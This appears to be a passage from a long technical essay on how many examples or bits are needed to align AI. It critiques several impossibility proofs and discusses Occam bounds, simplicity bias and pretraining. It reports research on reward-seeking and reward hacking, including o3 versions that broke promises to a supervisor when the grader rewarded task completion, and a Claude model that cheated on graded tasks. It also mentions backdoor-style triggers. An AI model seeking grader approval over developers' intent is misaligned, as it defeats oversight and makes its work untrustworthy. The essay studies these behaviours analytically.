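Here ν measures the distance between the agents' starting beliefs, and for a fixed ν the bound grows as MN²D. The bound also assumes that each bit of a message can change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a constant factor, and that the agents construct a common prior before discussing the objective, by reconciling their beliefs along a chain that links all D states. With 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts, 1,000 objectives, two agents and ν = 0.1, the bound is about 4 × 10⁵⁰² bits.

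Most of that number comes from the common prior. A developer who wants a model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes doesn't first have to agree with the model about the relative probability of every possible prompt. The theorem doesn't cover methods that skip this step.

Nayebi also proves that ideal agents can always reach agreement within a number of messages of the order of

M N² D + M³ N⁷ / (ε² δ²).

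The first term matches the stronger lower bound, which is why Nayebi calls the bounds closely matching. For 1,000 objectives, two agents, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 5 × 10¹⁷, ignoring constants. So even when D is small, the general theorems leave a gap between a lower bound of thousands of bits and an upper bound of hundreds of quadrillions of messages.

Real agents cannot calculate their expectations exactly and have to estimate them from samples. Nayebi gives a procedure for such agents whose running time is exponential in D. In one example with two agents, a common prior, a single objective and very loose tolerances, the formula still gives a step count with about 19 trillion digits. But this is an upper bound on the running time of one procedure, and a better one might be much faster.

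A lower bound also applies to agents of this kind. If two agents' priors differ by ν, the sampling procedure may need on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. Nayebi then chooses a "needle" disagreement of size about e⁻ᴰ, which raises the number of samples to the order of eᴰ. With only 100 states, that is about 3 × 10⁴³ samples, but the disagreement is only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, it can shift an expected score by no more than that. If neither agent has private information, they already agree to within any tolerance a developer would set.

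A rare state still matters if it is catastrophic, because an average score may then be the wrong measure. Nayebi infers that *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well in ways its designers did not want, is inevitable somewhere in a large state space, because finite sampling misses rare states with high losses. The sampling bound establishes that random sampling misses sufficiently rare states, but whether a model behaves badly in those states depends on how it generalises.

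Nayebi does not conclude that alignment is infeasible, and describes the results as grounds for cautious optimism. Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of objectives that people can agree on, and using adversarial testing to concentrate on safety-critical states instead of covering all states evenly. This advice is sensible even if the worst cases in the theorems are not typical.

### Are safe policies too rare to find?

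*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes much further and concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down every rule of good behaviour. Yao argues that teaching those rules takes a comprehensive set of examples, which nobody can produce without already having the complete rules. Yao calls this circle the Enumeration Paradox and presents five groups of theorems as confirmation.

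The paradox holds only for a learner with no inductive bias. Labelling an example also doesn't require a complete rule, since people can recognise a threatening letter without being able to define a threat.

One of the theorems counts *policies*, Yao's word for behaviours. With m input bits there are 2^m possible inputs and 2^(2^m) yes-or-no functions. If exactly one of these is safe, the safe fraction is 2^(−2^m), which is one in 65,536 for m = 4 and about 10⁻³⁰⁸ for m = 10. (Yao elsewhere defines m as the number of inputs that a system can label in every possible way. On that definition the fraction would be only 2^(−m).)

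The argument assumes that exactly one function is safe, which is a strong assumption. If ten of the 1,024 inputs in the m = 10 case are dangerous and any answer is acceptable on the rest, the fraction of functions that are safe is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. But the fraction would still be tiny if many inputs were dangerous, so relaxing this assumption isn't enough to answer the argument.

The bigger problem is that the fraction is the probability of getting a safe policy only if training picks a function uniformly at random, and no one trains models that way. Yao's example of the one safe function outputs 0 on every input, so it must be among the easiest functions to learn. The same fraction of functions, 10⁻³⁰⁸, correctly identify whether a ten-bit number is even, and a network can do that using only the last bit.

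### Do safe networks have zero volume?

In Yao's geometric theorem, each possible setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The theorem states that the settings that are safe with some margin ε have zero volume in this space, so a randomly chosen setting has zero probability of being one of them.

The proof defines the margin as the distance from the network's decision boundary to the nearest input, and counts a network as safe if its margin is at least ε. The margin changes continuously with the weights. From any safe setting of the weights, Yao steps in the direction that reduces the margin and concludes that unsafe settings lie arbitrarily close by.

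Continuity implies instead that the safe set has positive volume if even one setting has a margin strictly greater than the required margin ε. Suppose a filter scores every prompt for danger and blocks those above a threshold. Harmless prompts score at most 0.6 and dangerous ones at least 0.8. If the required margin is 0.05, every threshold from 0.65 to 0.75 is safe, which is a tenth of the range from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.70, the filter stays safe under any shift of up to 0.05. An arbitrarily small shift can make a safe filter unsafe only if its threshold is exactly 0.65 or 0.75. More generally, the settings whose margin is strictly greater than ε form an open set, so each has a small ball of safe settings around it.

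The final step of the proof would fail even if unsafe settings lay arbitrarily close to every safe one. Rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every irrational number, yet the irrationals make up the full length of the number line.

Yao's own simulation also contradicts the claim that safe policies have zero volume. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. Yao cites this as evidence that safe policies are extremely rare, but the expected number would be 0 if they had zero volume. These policies are simple and a 1% limit is lax, so the simulation is not evidence that safe language models are common.

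Yao tries to cover such limits with a theorem that extends the zero-volume result to every positive error tolerance. Its proof treats the policies that meet a loose limit as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, which is backwards. The conclusion can't be right either, because every policy passes at a tolerance of 100%, so the theorem would give the space of all policies zero volume.

A further theorem states that training paths almost never meet the safe set, but it assumes that the set is thin and that paths avoid thin sets. Training is directed, so it can approach a thin set. For example, the minimum of the surface x² + y² is a single point with no area, yet gradient descent with a suitable step size gets arbitrarily close to it from every starting position.

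### An infinite penalty does not make a model unsafe

Yao's statistical argument uses a PAC-Bayes bound whose penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the learned distribution over policies is from the prior. If the prior gives the safe set probability zero, a learned distribution concentrated on that set has infinite KL divergence from the prior. Yao infers that learning safety would require infinite data.

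But PAC-Bayes bounds are upper bounds, so an infinite penalty only makes the bound vacuous. The model may still be perfectly safe.

In the full proof, Yao tries to derive a lower bound by adding two premises. One is that the KL divergence must be finite when the dataset is finite, which PAC-Bayes theory does not require. Any single network has probability zero under a smooth prior over weights, so this premise would rule out every ordinary trained network, safe or unsafe.

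The other premise is that every policy outside the safe set has at least some fixed, positive amount of risk. This conflicts with the paper's assumption elsewhere that the safety loss varies continuously with the weights. If a continuous loss is zero at one setting of the weights and positive at another, it takes every value in between along the path connecting them, so some settings have arbitrarily small positive risk.

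Some of Yao's other results are sound but narrower than the conclusions drawn from them. A network can encode a logical formula so that it misbehaves exactly when the formula is false. Proving that the network never misbehaves is then as hard as proving that the formula is always true, which is a standard hard problem. Yao extends this result to error tolerances below 2^(−m), where m is the number of input bits, and argues that it covers a tolerance of one in a billion for any sufficiently complex system. But 2^(−m) shrinks as m grows, so the theorem covers that tolerance only up to m = 29. A network that size has about 540 million possible inputs, and a computer could check them all.

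Yao also notes that seeing a one-in-a-million disaster takes about a million random samples, but a developer can write examples of disasters on purpose, as a teacher would. There are only short proof sketches, and no estimates of the quantities involved, for the claims that safety rules contain more information than any network can store and that improving capability generally harms safety.

### Limits on human feedback

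The other two papers are about how models learn from people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training steers the model towards outputs with high predicted reward.

*Position* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF faces a trilemma: no system can simultaneously represent diverse human values accurately, withstand adversarial inputs and changing conditions, and use resources that grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. On its account, achieving a representation error of at most 0.01 and a robustness failure rate of at most 0.001 for a global population would take on the order of 2^d operations, where d is the number of dimensions of context. It gives a range of 10¹⁶ to 10⁵¹ operations. One modern AI chip could perform 10¹⁶ operations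 in about ten seconds, but no computer could perform 10⁵¹.

The paper doesn't derive the 2^d formula, and the formula doesn't obviously follow from its definitions. A policy counts as representative if the estimate of its average value to the population is accurate to within ε. Estimating an average to a given accuracy doesn't take more samples as the population grows. If people's valuations lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,000, randomly chosen people are enough for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. Sahoo and colleagues say 10 to 100 million samples are needed.

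The 18,000 people are enough to evaluate one fixed policy, but choosing among many policies takes more. An accurate average can also hide a minority whom the policy serves badly. The definition doesn't capture this problem, although it is one of the paper's main concerns. A complexity of 2^d would make sense if each combination of d yes-or-no features of the context had its own unrelated right answer. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their "complexity sketches" use worst-case reasoning and may overstate the complexity in particular settings. They suggest workarounds similar to Nayebi's, such as focusing on about 30 core values or testing against about 100 realistic threats.

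Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, derives a limit that more labels cannot remove. A person has some aim in mind, forms a judgement that captures part of it, and then expresses part of that judgement as feedback. The *capacity* C is a cap on how many bits about the aim can get through both stages. Suppose there are K equally likely aims, each with its own right action, and any other action counts as an error. Then, with C in bits,

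error ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ K.

With 1,000 possible aims and 3 bits of capacity, the model is wrong at least 60% of the time, however many training examples it gets.

In Cao's model, the aim is new each time and the learner gets a single feedback signal about it. A million earlier examples can teach the learner how people express themselves, but they cannot supply what the current message left out. The model is reasonable for a vague request from a user whom the system cannot question, but poor for a lasting rule, such as a ban on helping with weapons, about which many people can give feedback. If the aim stays the same and each answer adds 3 new bits, three answers reduce the bound to zero.

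Repeating judgements doesn't help when every rater makes the same mistake. If no rater can spot a certain kind of bug in a program, a thousand raters will approve the buggy program as readily as one. In that case the developer needs better judgements, and Cao is right to emphasise capacity.

The required capacity grows only with the logarithm of the number of aims, K, so going from a thousand possible aims to a million raises log₂ K from about 10 to about 20. Cao pairs the lower bound with a PAC-Bayes upper bound and uses the same capacity to cap the upper bound's penalty. Because the KL divergence may grow by C for every example, this cap never falls below √(C/2), with C in nats. When C is 3 bits, that minimum is 102%, so the upper bound is vacuous however much data the developer collects.

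### The assumptions that decide the results

The largest numbers in Nayebi's general bound come from independent requirements, as would the 2^d in the trilemma. Independent requirements also make Cao's log₂ K enormous if K counts every possible labelling of the prompts. But many real requirements overlap. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent is much the same requirement in English, in French and in verse. Yao points out that others, such as legal statutes and cultural taboos, are fairly arbitrary. A developer may have to supply those one by one. A million arbitrary yes-or-no rules would take about a million bits, which is a lot of work for human raters but a tiny fraction of the 1.6 × 10¹³ bits in the trillion-parameter network considered earlier.

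Yao's verification result assumes that safety must be perfect, and so does Yao's theorem that, for any finite set of tests, some unsafe policy passes them all. The second result is the one-bad-prompt class in another form. This assumption is harder to dismiss, partly because, as Yao argues, a capable system might seek out its own edge cases. Yao also calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second with an error rate of one in a billion would still fail about every 12 days. If each failure were a catastrophe, a small average error would not be enough. The theorems show that finite testing alone cannot rule out such failures in an arbitrary network, but not that a particular network has them.

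The uniform prior is the least defensible of the three. Yao needs it to infer that safe functions are hard to find because they are rare, but it does not describe any training method in use. In practice, the difficulty depends on which functions a real training method tends to produce.

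## How many examples are needed if the learner prefers simple behaviours?

The largest numbers so far come from assuming that the learner is equally likely to adopt any behaviour that fits the examples. Suppose instead that the learner ranks all behaviours in advance and adopts the highest-ranked one that fits. The examples then have to rule out only the behaviours that rank above the target.

### Teaching a learner that has preferences

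*The Teaching Complexity of Erasing Pattern Languages With Bounded Variable Frequency* (Gao, 2019) describes a model of this kind called *preference-based teaching*. The examples only need to rule out rivals that the learner does not rank below the target. The *preference-based teaching dimension* of a class is the number of examples needed to teach its hardest target, under the ranking that makes this number smallest. It is never larger than the ordinary teaching dimension.

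In the one-bad-prompt class over 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts, the ordinary teaching dimension is 10⁵⁰⁰. If the learner ranks "never misbehaves" first, the teacher needs no examples to teach that behaviour, because the learner adopts it by default. Every other behaviour takes one example, its bad prompt. The dimension therefore falls from 10⁵⁰⁰ to 1 for the same class.

A different ranking can eliminate the entire reduction in examples. If the learner ranks k of the misbehaving rivals level with "never misbehaves" or above it, the teacher has to show k acceptable prompts, one for each rival. With k = 1,000, this would take an afternoon. With no preferences, k is 10⁵⁰⁰ again. The number of examples needed therefore depends on how many rivals the learner ranks level with or above the target behaviour, and how many of them a single example can rule out. The size of the class matters only through its effect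 on those two numbers.

Sometimes a preference for the longest rule is more useful than a preference for the shortest. In one of Gao's classes, each rule is a sequence of letters, and a string satisfies the rule if it contains those letters in that order, with anything in between. "Carpet" and "chant" both satisfy the rule c, a, t. If the learner has no preference among rules, a teacher can convey this one with two examples. The string "cat", labelled positive, eliminates every rule that requires some other letter or order, which leaves only c, a, t and looser rules such as c, t. The string "acta", labelled negative, eliminates the looser rules, because it contains every shorter part of the sequence but never c, a and t in order. If the learner prefers the longest sequence that fits, "cat" is enough. A learner that preferred the shortest would respond to "cat" by choosing the empty sequence,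 which every string satisfies.

### The Occam bound

With random examples, a preference for short descriptions gives a guarantee called the *Occam bound*. It uses a code, fixed before anyone looks at the data, that assigns each behaviour h a description of K(h) bits. No description may be the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where one ends. For any such code, the numbers 2^(−K(h)) sum to at most 1, even if there are infinitely many behaviours.

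This proof is the same as the one for finite classes, except that it gives short behaviours a larger share of the permitted failure probability δ instead of dividing δ equally among all behaviours.

1. Give behaviour h the share δ × 2^(−K(h)). All the shares together come to at most δ.
2. A behaviour whose error is above ε fits m random examples with probability at most e^(−εm). Choose ε separately for each behaviour, so that this probability equals its share. Solving for ε gives (K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.
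3. Add up the shares. With probability at least 1 − δ, no behaviour both fits all m examples and has an error above its own ε.

So, for any behaviour of K bits that fits all the examples,

error ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For K = 1,000, m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is (693 + 3)/100,000, or about 0.7%. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the class. Even if the class contained all 2^(10⁵⁰⁰) ways to allow or refuse prompts, a 1,000-bit behaviour that fits 100,000 examples would be wrong at most 0.7% of the time. If the behaviour makes some mistakes on the examples, a similar argument limits its true error to its training error plus about 5.9 percentage points.

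The bound's usefulness depends on the code used to describe the behaviour. Writing out the weights of the trillion-parameter network takes 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and the formula then gives the same quadrillion examples as before. The bound becomes vacuous when the description is longer than about 1.44 bits per example. With 100,000 examples, the description must fit into about 18 kilobytes to avoid this.

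The code must also be fixed before training. Some code always describes the learned behaviour in one bit, so if the code could be chosen afterwards, any behaviour would count as simple. A code fixed in advance can give 1,000-bit descriptions to at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ behaviours, a tiny share of the allow-or-refuse class. Anyone using such a code is betting that one of these behaviours fits the data. If none does, the theorem still holds but gives no useful guarantee.

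In the one-bad-prompt class, preferring simple behaviours can greatly reduce the number of examples needed for one behaviour while barely raising it for the rest. Suppose the code is 0 for "never misbehaves" and, for every other behaviour, 1 followed by the 1,661 bits that identify its bad prompt. Certifying an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence then takes 369 random examples for "never misbehaves". It takes about 115,500 for a behaviour with a trigger, slightly more than under the plain finite-class bound. But like any PAC guarantee, this one covers only average error, so 369 acceptable prompts are no evidence that a rare trigger is absent.

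### Infinite classes

A ranking can also come from a set of weights. *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes* (Hernández-Orallo and Telle, 2018) gives each behaviour a weight for how plausible the learner finds it before seeing any examples. The learner adopts the heaviest behaviour that fits the examples. The *biased teaching dimension* of a behaviour is the smallest number of examples needed for the learner to adopt it.

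Their worked example is an infinite class in which the ordinary teaching dimension of each listed behaviour is infinite. The heaviest behaviour, with weight 0.30, needs no examples. A behaviour with weight 0.05 has three heavier rivals and needs two examples, one to eliminate two of the rivals and one to eliminate the third. A behaviour with weight 0.01 needs only one, because a single input separates it from every behaviour listed above it. An implausible behaviour can therefore need fewer examples than a more plausible one.

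For many infinite classes, the worst case remains infinite even for a learner that prefers simple behaviours, because there are always behaviours further down its ranking that need more examples. Hernández-Orallo and Telle therefore look at the average. This requires a second set of weights, the *sampling distribution*, which gives the probability that each behaviour is the target. They require it to rank behaviours in the same order as the learner does. To keep the average finite, the probability of complex targets must also fall fast enough to outweigh the growing number of examples they need. In one illustration, targets of complexity k need at most k² examples on average, and each step up in complexity is five-sixths as likely as the one before. The overall average is then at most 66. If the number of examples doubled at each step instead, the average would be infinite under the same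 sampling distribution.

They apply this to everything that a computer program can decide. The complexity of a behaviour is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and a target whose shortest program has K bits is drawn with probability 2^(−K). For one way of coding programs, they give an upper bound of 1 + √2, about 2.4, on the average number of examples needed. The proof undercounts the programs and averages over the wrong set, but correcting both errors still gives a bound just under 10.

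The average of fewer than ten examples, over all computable behaviours, depends heavily on the sampling distribution, so it is weaker evidence against the worst-case results than it first appears. Half the probability goes to the code's only one-bit program, and the learner adopts that program's behaviour with no examples. Hernández-Orallo and Telle state that spreading the probability over more varied targets raises the average. A teacher would also have to check whether simpler programs compute the same function as the target, which no algorithm can do in general.

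That obstacle disappears for finite-state machines, which read a string one symbol at a time and whose only memory is which of k states they are in. There are 2 distinct behaviours with one state, 24 with two, 1,028 with three and 56,014 with four. A teacher can always identify a k-state machine from its outputs on all strings of up to 2k − 2 symbols, which is fewer than 2^(2k−1) examples. With that loose limit, the probability of needing k states must shrink faster than 4^(−k) for the sum to stay finite. Hernández-Orallo and Telle suggest a distribution that puts most of its weight on machines with two or three states, and say the average number of examples is then below 22, but the terms they list add up to about 25.

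A developer has one behaviour in mind, not a random draw from one of these distributions, so a low average is relevant only if that behaviour is short in the learner's language. *When Redundancy Matters* (Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024) reports somewhat encouraging results from experiments with a general-purpose programming language called P3. The learner guessed the simplest program consistent with the examples, and the teacher looked for the smallest set of examples that would produce the right guess. These sets usually took up less space than the programs they identified, because the learner's preference for simple programs ruled out the others that fit the examples.

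### Do neural networks have such a bias?

Neural networks certainly have some bias. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained could fit random labels perfectly, yet it did far better on new images than the roughly 10% expected from choosing at random among all the functions that fit the training data. This comparison doesn't show whether the bias is towards simple functions, but a short calculation is enough to determine that for one very simple function.

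Suppose a network takes ten bits as input and outputs 0 or 1. It has a first hidden layer of 1,024 units, a second of 40 units and a single output unit. Each hidden unit passes on its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network outputs 1 when the output unit's weighted sum is above zero. With suitable weights, it can compute any of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions from ten bits to one, because the first layer has enough units to detect each possible input separately.

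Suppose each weight is drawn at random and is as likely to be negative as positive. All 40 of the output unit's weights are then negative with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. When they are, the network answers 0 on every input, whatever the other weights are, because the 40 units in the second layer never send a negative value. If all functions were equally likely, the probability of this always-0 function would be about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Yao's counting argument used this function as the unique safe policy, and Yao's estimate of its probability is too small by a factor of at least 10²⁹⁵.

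The same calculation gives a description length, because a code can assign each function log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up, where p is the probability that random weights produce it. "Always 0" then needs at most 40 bits, compared with 1,024 in a code that gives every function the same length. By the Occam bound, certifying it to within 1% takes about 3,100 examples instead of 71,000.

The calculation shows that a network can be capable of expressing every function and still be enormously more likely to produce some than others. It falls far short of showing that large models favour simple behaviours in general, because a constant function is the extreme case and the calculation uses random weights rather than trained ones. Gradient descent has its own biases, and the structure of the training data also matters. The calculation is the same whether 0 stands for "refuse" or "allow".

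### The simplest fit can be the wrong one

A learner can find a simple behaviour that fits every example and still not do what the developer wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

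This is consistent with the Occam bound, because "run right" is short, fits all the training levels, and has a very low error on new levels of the same kind. More of those levels would only tighten the bound. In terms of preference-based teaching, "run right" ranked above "get the coin", and no training level distinguished the two. One level with the coin somewhere else would have ruled out "run right".

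The objection becomes much harder to answer when no example can separate the two. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made an argument of this kind in 2018 about inferring what people want from what they do. Suppose an observer explains a person's behaviour by a set of preferences and a planner that turns them into actions. Someone who keeps smoking might value smoking and act sensibly on that, or might want to stop but be bad at stopping.

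Any explanation with a perfectly rational planner has a reversed version, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and always chooses the worst available action by that standard. The two reversals cancel, so both explanations predict the same action in every possible situation, and no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish them.

A preference for short explanations gives an observer no reason to settle on the true account of somebody's values and weaknesses, and may steer them away from it. Reversing an account, so that the person wants the opposite and reliably fails to get it, adds only a few bits. Another explanation is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. This takes only a fixed number of bits more than the shortest description of the behaviour, and no explanation that predicts the behaviour can be much shorter, since it must contain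 the information needed to reproduce it. The true account might well be longer, because it also has to specify which actions express the person's values and which are mistakes. The observer therefore needs some further assumption about people, such as that they usually mean what they say on reflection.

The argument applies to inferring preferences from behaviour. A developer who directly labels outputs as acceptable or unacceptable avoids that problem if the labels are right. But the labels often come from an automated grader or from people who make systematic mistakes. The behaviour "produce whatever the grader will approve" then fits every label, including the mistaken ones, so it fits the data better than the intended behaviour wherever the grader errs.

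### Evidence of reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot measure this, because a reward-seeking model and one that follows the developer's intentions behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

They change the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. The first copy's documents describe a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and a developer whose leadership values honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values completing the task at all costs. Both copies then face a coding task that the model can finish only by breaking a promise it has made to a supervisor. The first copy should keep the promise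 more often than the second if behaviour follows the developer's wishes, and less often if it follows what the grader rewards.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during the run, though unevenly, across 14 coding evaluations with more trivial preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. Behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two parties against each other and neither was a grader.

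Deliberately training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The usual way to correct a wrong rule is to vary the training, for example by adding the level with the coin elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this works for a model that predicts what the grader will reward. If its predictions are correct, the model earns full reward in every new environment, so training there doesn't penalise it. Training can distinguish this strategy from the intended one only with an example where the grader rewards the intended behaviour but the model expects it to reward something else, and a capable model will rarely make that mistake.

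### Does varied training make matters worse?

More varied training environments might even encourage reward-seeking. Suppose a model can either handle each environment with a separate habit that takes 1,000 bits to describe, or learn a general method for guessing what graders want, which takes 50,000 bits once and 500 more for each environment. With ten environments, the habits take far fewer bits in total, but with more than 100, the general method takes fewer.

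The blog post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion by simulating training. In its model, each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or does not, and training reinforces whichever kind of attempt scores better. Improvements in one environment partly carry over to similar ones. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skill, then training on enough different environments will make it dominant, even if it is very rare at the start. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that skill gained on a task without reasoning about reward does not help the learner when it does reason about reward.

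Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about how traits spread have been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to give researchers a shared basis for testing them. One simple pressure is selection by correlation. Suppose half of a model's answers show a trait, and 60% of those earn a reward, compared with 40% of the rest. If training reweights answers in proportion to reward, the share with the trait rises from 50% to 60% in one step, whether or not the trait caused the success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports this pattern in a small artificial system where reward depended on an action's hidden quality. Traits spread if they were positively correlated with quality and declined if they were negatively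 correlated with it.

Reward-seeking is not the only strategy that works everywhere, however. "Work out what the user wants and do it" is also a single rule that serves many environments, and it would also beat the separate habits in the calculation with bits. One commenter on *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic generalises very well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Another argued that if a model needs the task-specific skill in any case, reasoning about reward is unnecessary extra work, so training would not favour it. Variety counts against narrow habits, but which general strategy replaces them depends on how often the grader is wrong and on the model's starting point.

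The more hopeful replies mostly concern the model's starting point. A strategy that a model already frequently uses produces most of the rewarded answers and so receives most of the reinforcement. *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, calls this effect "rich-get-richer". If the intended behaviour is well established before reinforcement learning begins, it may keep its lead over a rival that earns the same reward. This reply is weaker where the grader makes mistakes, because reward-seeking then earns more than the intended behaviour.

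The essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two experiments on how far a bad lesson spreads. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Some people in AI safety found this encouraging, because a few good examples might spread just as widely. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most defective training environments they could find, which rewarded cheating. It cheated freely on graded tasks, but on alignment tests that involved no hacking or grading it did no worse than the ordinary model. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, though the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that the request was a graded task and making the grader visible.

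"Cheat when there is a grader" takes longer to state in English than "behave badly", yet it describes that model better. For a trained model, the description length that matters depends on what the model could already represent compactly, not on length in English. A behaviour that would take millions of bits to specify from nothing can therefore be simple for a pretrained model.

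## Does pretraining reduce the number of examples needed?

Developers almost always *pretrain* a language model before teaching it from labelled examples. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. *Fine-tuning* on examples of the wanted behaviour comes afterwards and is far shorter. The pretraining text includes the words of patient experts, liars, bureaucrats and villains, and a model that predicts them all well must in some form represent how each would continue. The fine-tuning examples may then only have to indicate which of these behaviours the developer wants. If so, the K in the Occam bound should be the length of a description of that behaviour for someone who already has the pretrained model.

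### Selecting a persona

Suppose pretraining gives a model 1,000 *personas*, each a complete way of responding to every prompt, and the developer wants one of them. Specifying which one takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). Without the pretrained model, the developer would have to describe the whole persona, including its grammar and its knowledge of the world. If the smallest network that could reproduce its responses had a billion 16-bit weights, this description could take 16 billion bits.

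For an error of 1% with 95% confidence, the finite-class formula gives about 990 random examples in the first case and about 1.1 trillion in the second. In the first case, a helpful teacher needs at most 999 examples, one to rule out each rival persona, and only 10 if each example rules out half of the remaining rivals.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a single yes-or-no label can sometimes settle which of many rules is correct. If 999 personas would refuse a certain request and one would comply, seeing the model's teacher comply identifies the persona and resolves all of the uncertainty, about 10 bits. But a refusal eliminates only one candidate. Averaged over 1,000 equally likely targets, the label provides about 0.01 bits of information, and no yes-or-no label can provide more than one bit on average.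 Reducing the number of examples therefore depends on choosing ones that distinguish the persona the developer wants from the others.

The calculation also assumes that the wanted behaviour is on the list. If a company wants one of the personas plus 200 arbitrary yes-or-no house rules, it has to supply another 200 bits, because pretraining could not have taught the model to predict those rules. Unwanted additions can also take few bits to specify. A persona that turns malicious at one of 4,096 common words takes 12 extra bits. If the trigger is a random 100-token prompt, it takes about 1,661, as it would without pretraining.

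A pretrained model can serve as the code in the Occam bound only if the examples were not in its pretraining text, because the bound requires a code that was fixed before the examples were seen.

### From 1,000 examples to a few hundred bytes

In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000 examples, and the resulting model, LIMA, followed instructions well. They proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which format and style to use. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond 1,000 examples.

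Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, found a way to make both observations precise. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length of P : program P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T }.

No algorithm can compute this minimum, so they searched for short programs, whose lengths are upper bounds on it. A program could contain a prompt, a small set of extra weights, or training examples and the code to train on them. They compressed prompts and examples using the model itself, so text the model could already predict took up little space.

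The pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of grade-school maths problems. A 4,358-bit program raised the score of the largest model, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2%. Under the version of the Occam bound for imperfect fits, about 150,000 examples would be enough to certify that program's accuracy to within 10 percentage points. If the description had to include all 32 billion weights at 16 bits each, about 18 trillion examples would be needed.

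Higher scores required much larger programs. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, kept improving at maths until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After its developers' full post-training, meaning all the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, a program of around a kilobyte was enough to get the model close to its best score. The post-training data included training problems for this task, which may account for part of the effect. A few hundred bytes can therefore improve a model's performance a lot, but the critics of the hypothesis were right that this isn't enough to reach the model's best performance.

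How much information a set of examples has to supply depends on whether it *elicits* an ability the model already has or *teaches* a new one. Donoway and colleagues measure this by adding up the bits the model needs to encode each training answer before it learns from that answer, then subtracting the bits the finished model needs to encode the same number of new answers. In the persona case, the first ten answers might take one bit each and the rest none, for a total of 10 bits. A thousand random labels take 1,000 bits during training, and a thousand new ones still take 1,000 bits afterwards, so the model has learned nothing that carries over. When examples are drawn at random from 1,000 unrelated facts, it takes about 7,500 examples for every fact to appear at least once.

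Experiments on real models fit this distinction. *Bits That Count* found that a few bits, in many cases from a single example, could unlock much of a model's best performance when the ability was already there, and that teaching a new ability took orders of magnitude more bits. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 worked solutions written by another model, DeepSeek R1, was enough to bring out substantial reasoning ability in a model with 32 billion parameters. The same training did little for versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, or made them worse. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap.

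### Who pays for the bits?

Nayebi's theorem sets a minimum number of bits for people and machines to agree on a set of objectives. When Nayebi presented it online, a commenter suggested that pretraining might make a large number of bits less of a problem, because human values could be long, complicated and fragile, yet almost entirely deducible from the pretraining text. The developer would then only have to supply a pointer to them.

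Nayebi answered that this doesn't avoid the bound, because a pointer is a compressed index into a large space of hypotheses, and the ambiguity has to be resolved during pretraining instead. On this argument, the bound applies at whatever stage the bits are obtained. The commenter agreed, but replied that 30 trillion tokens come to about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

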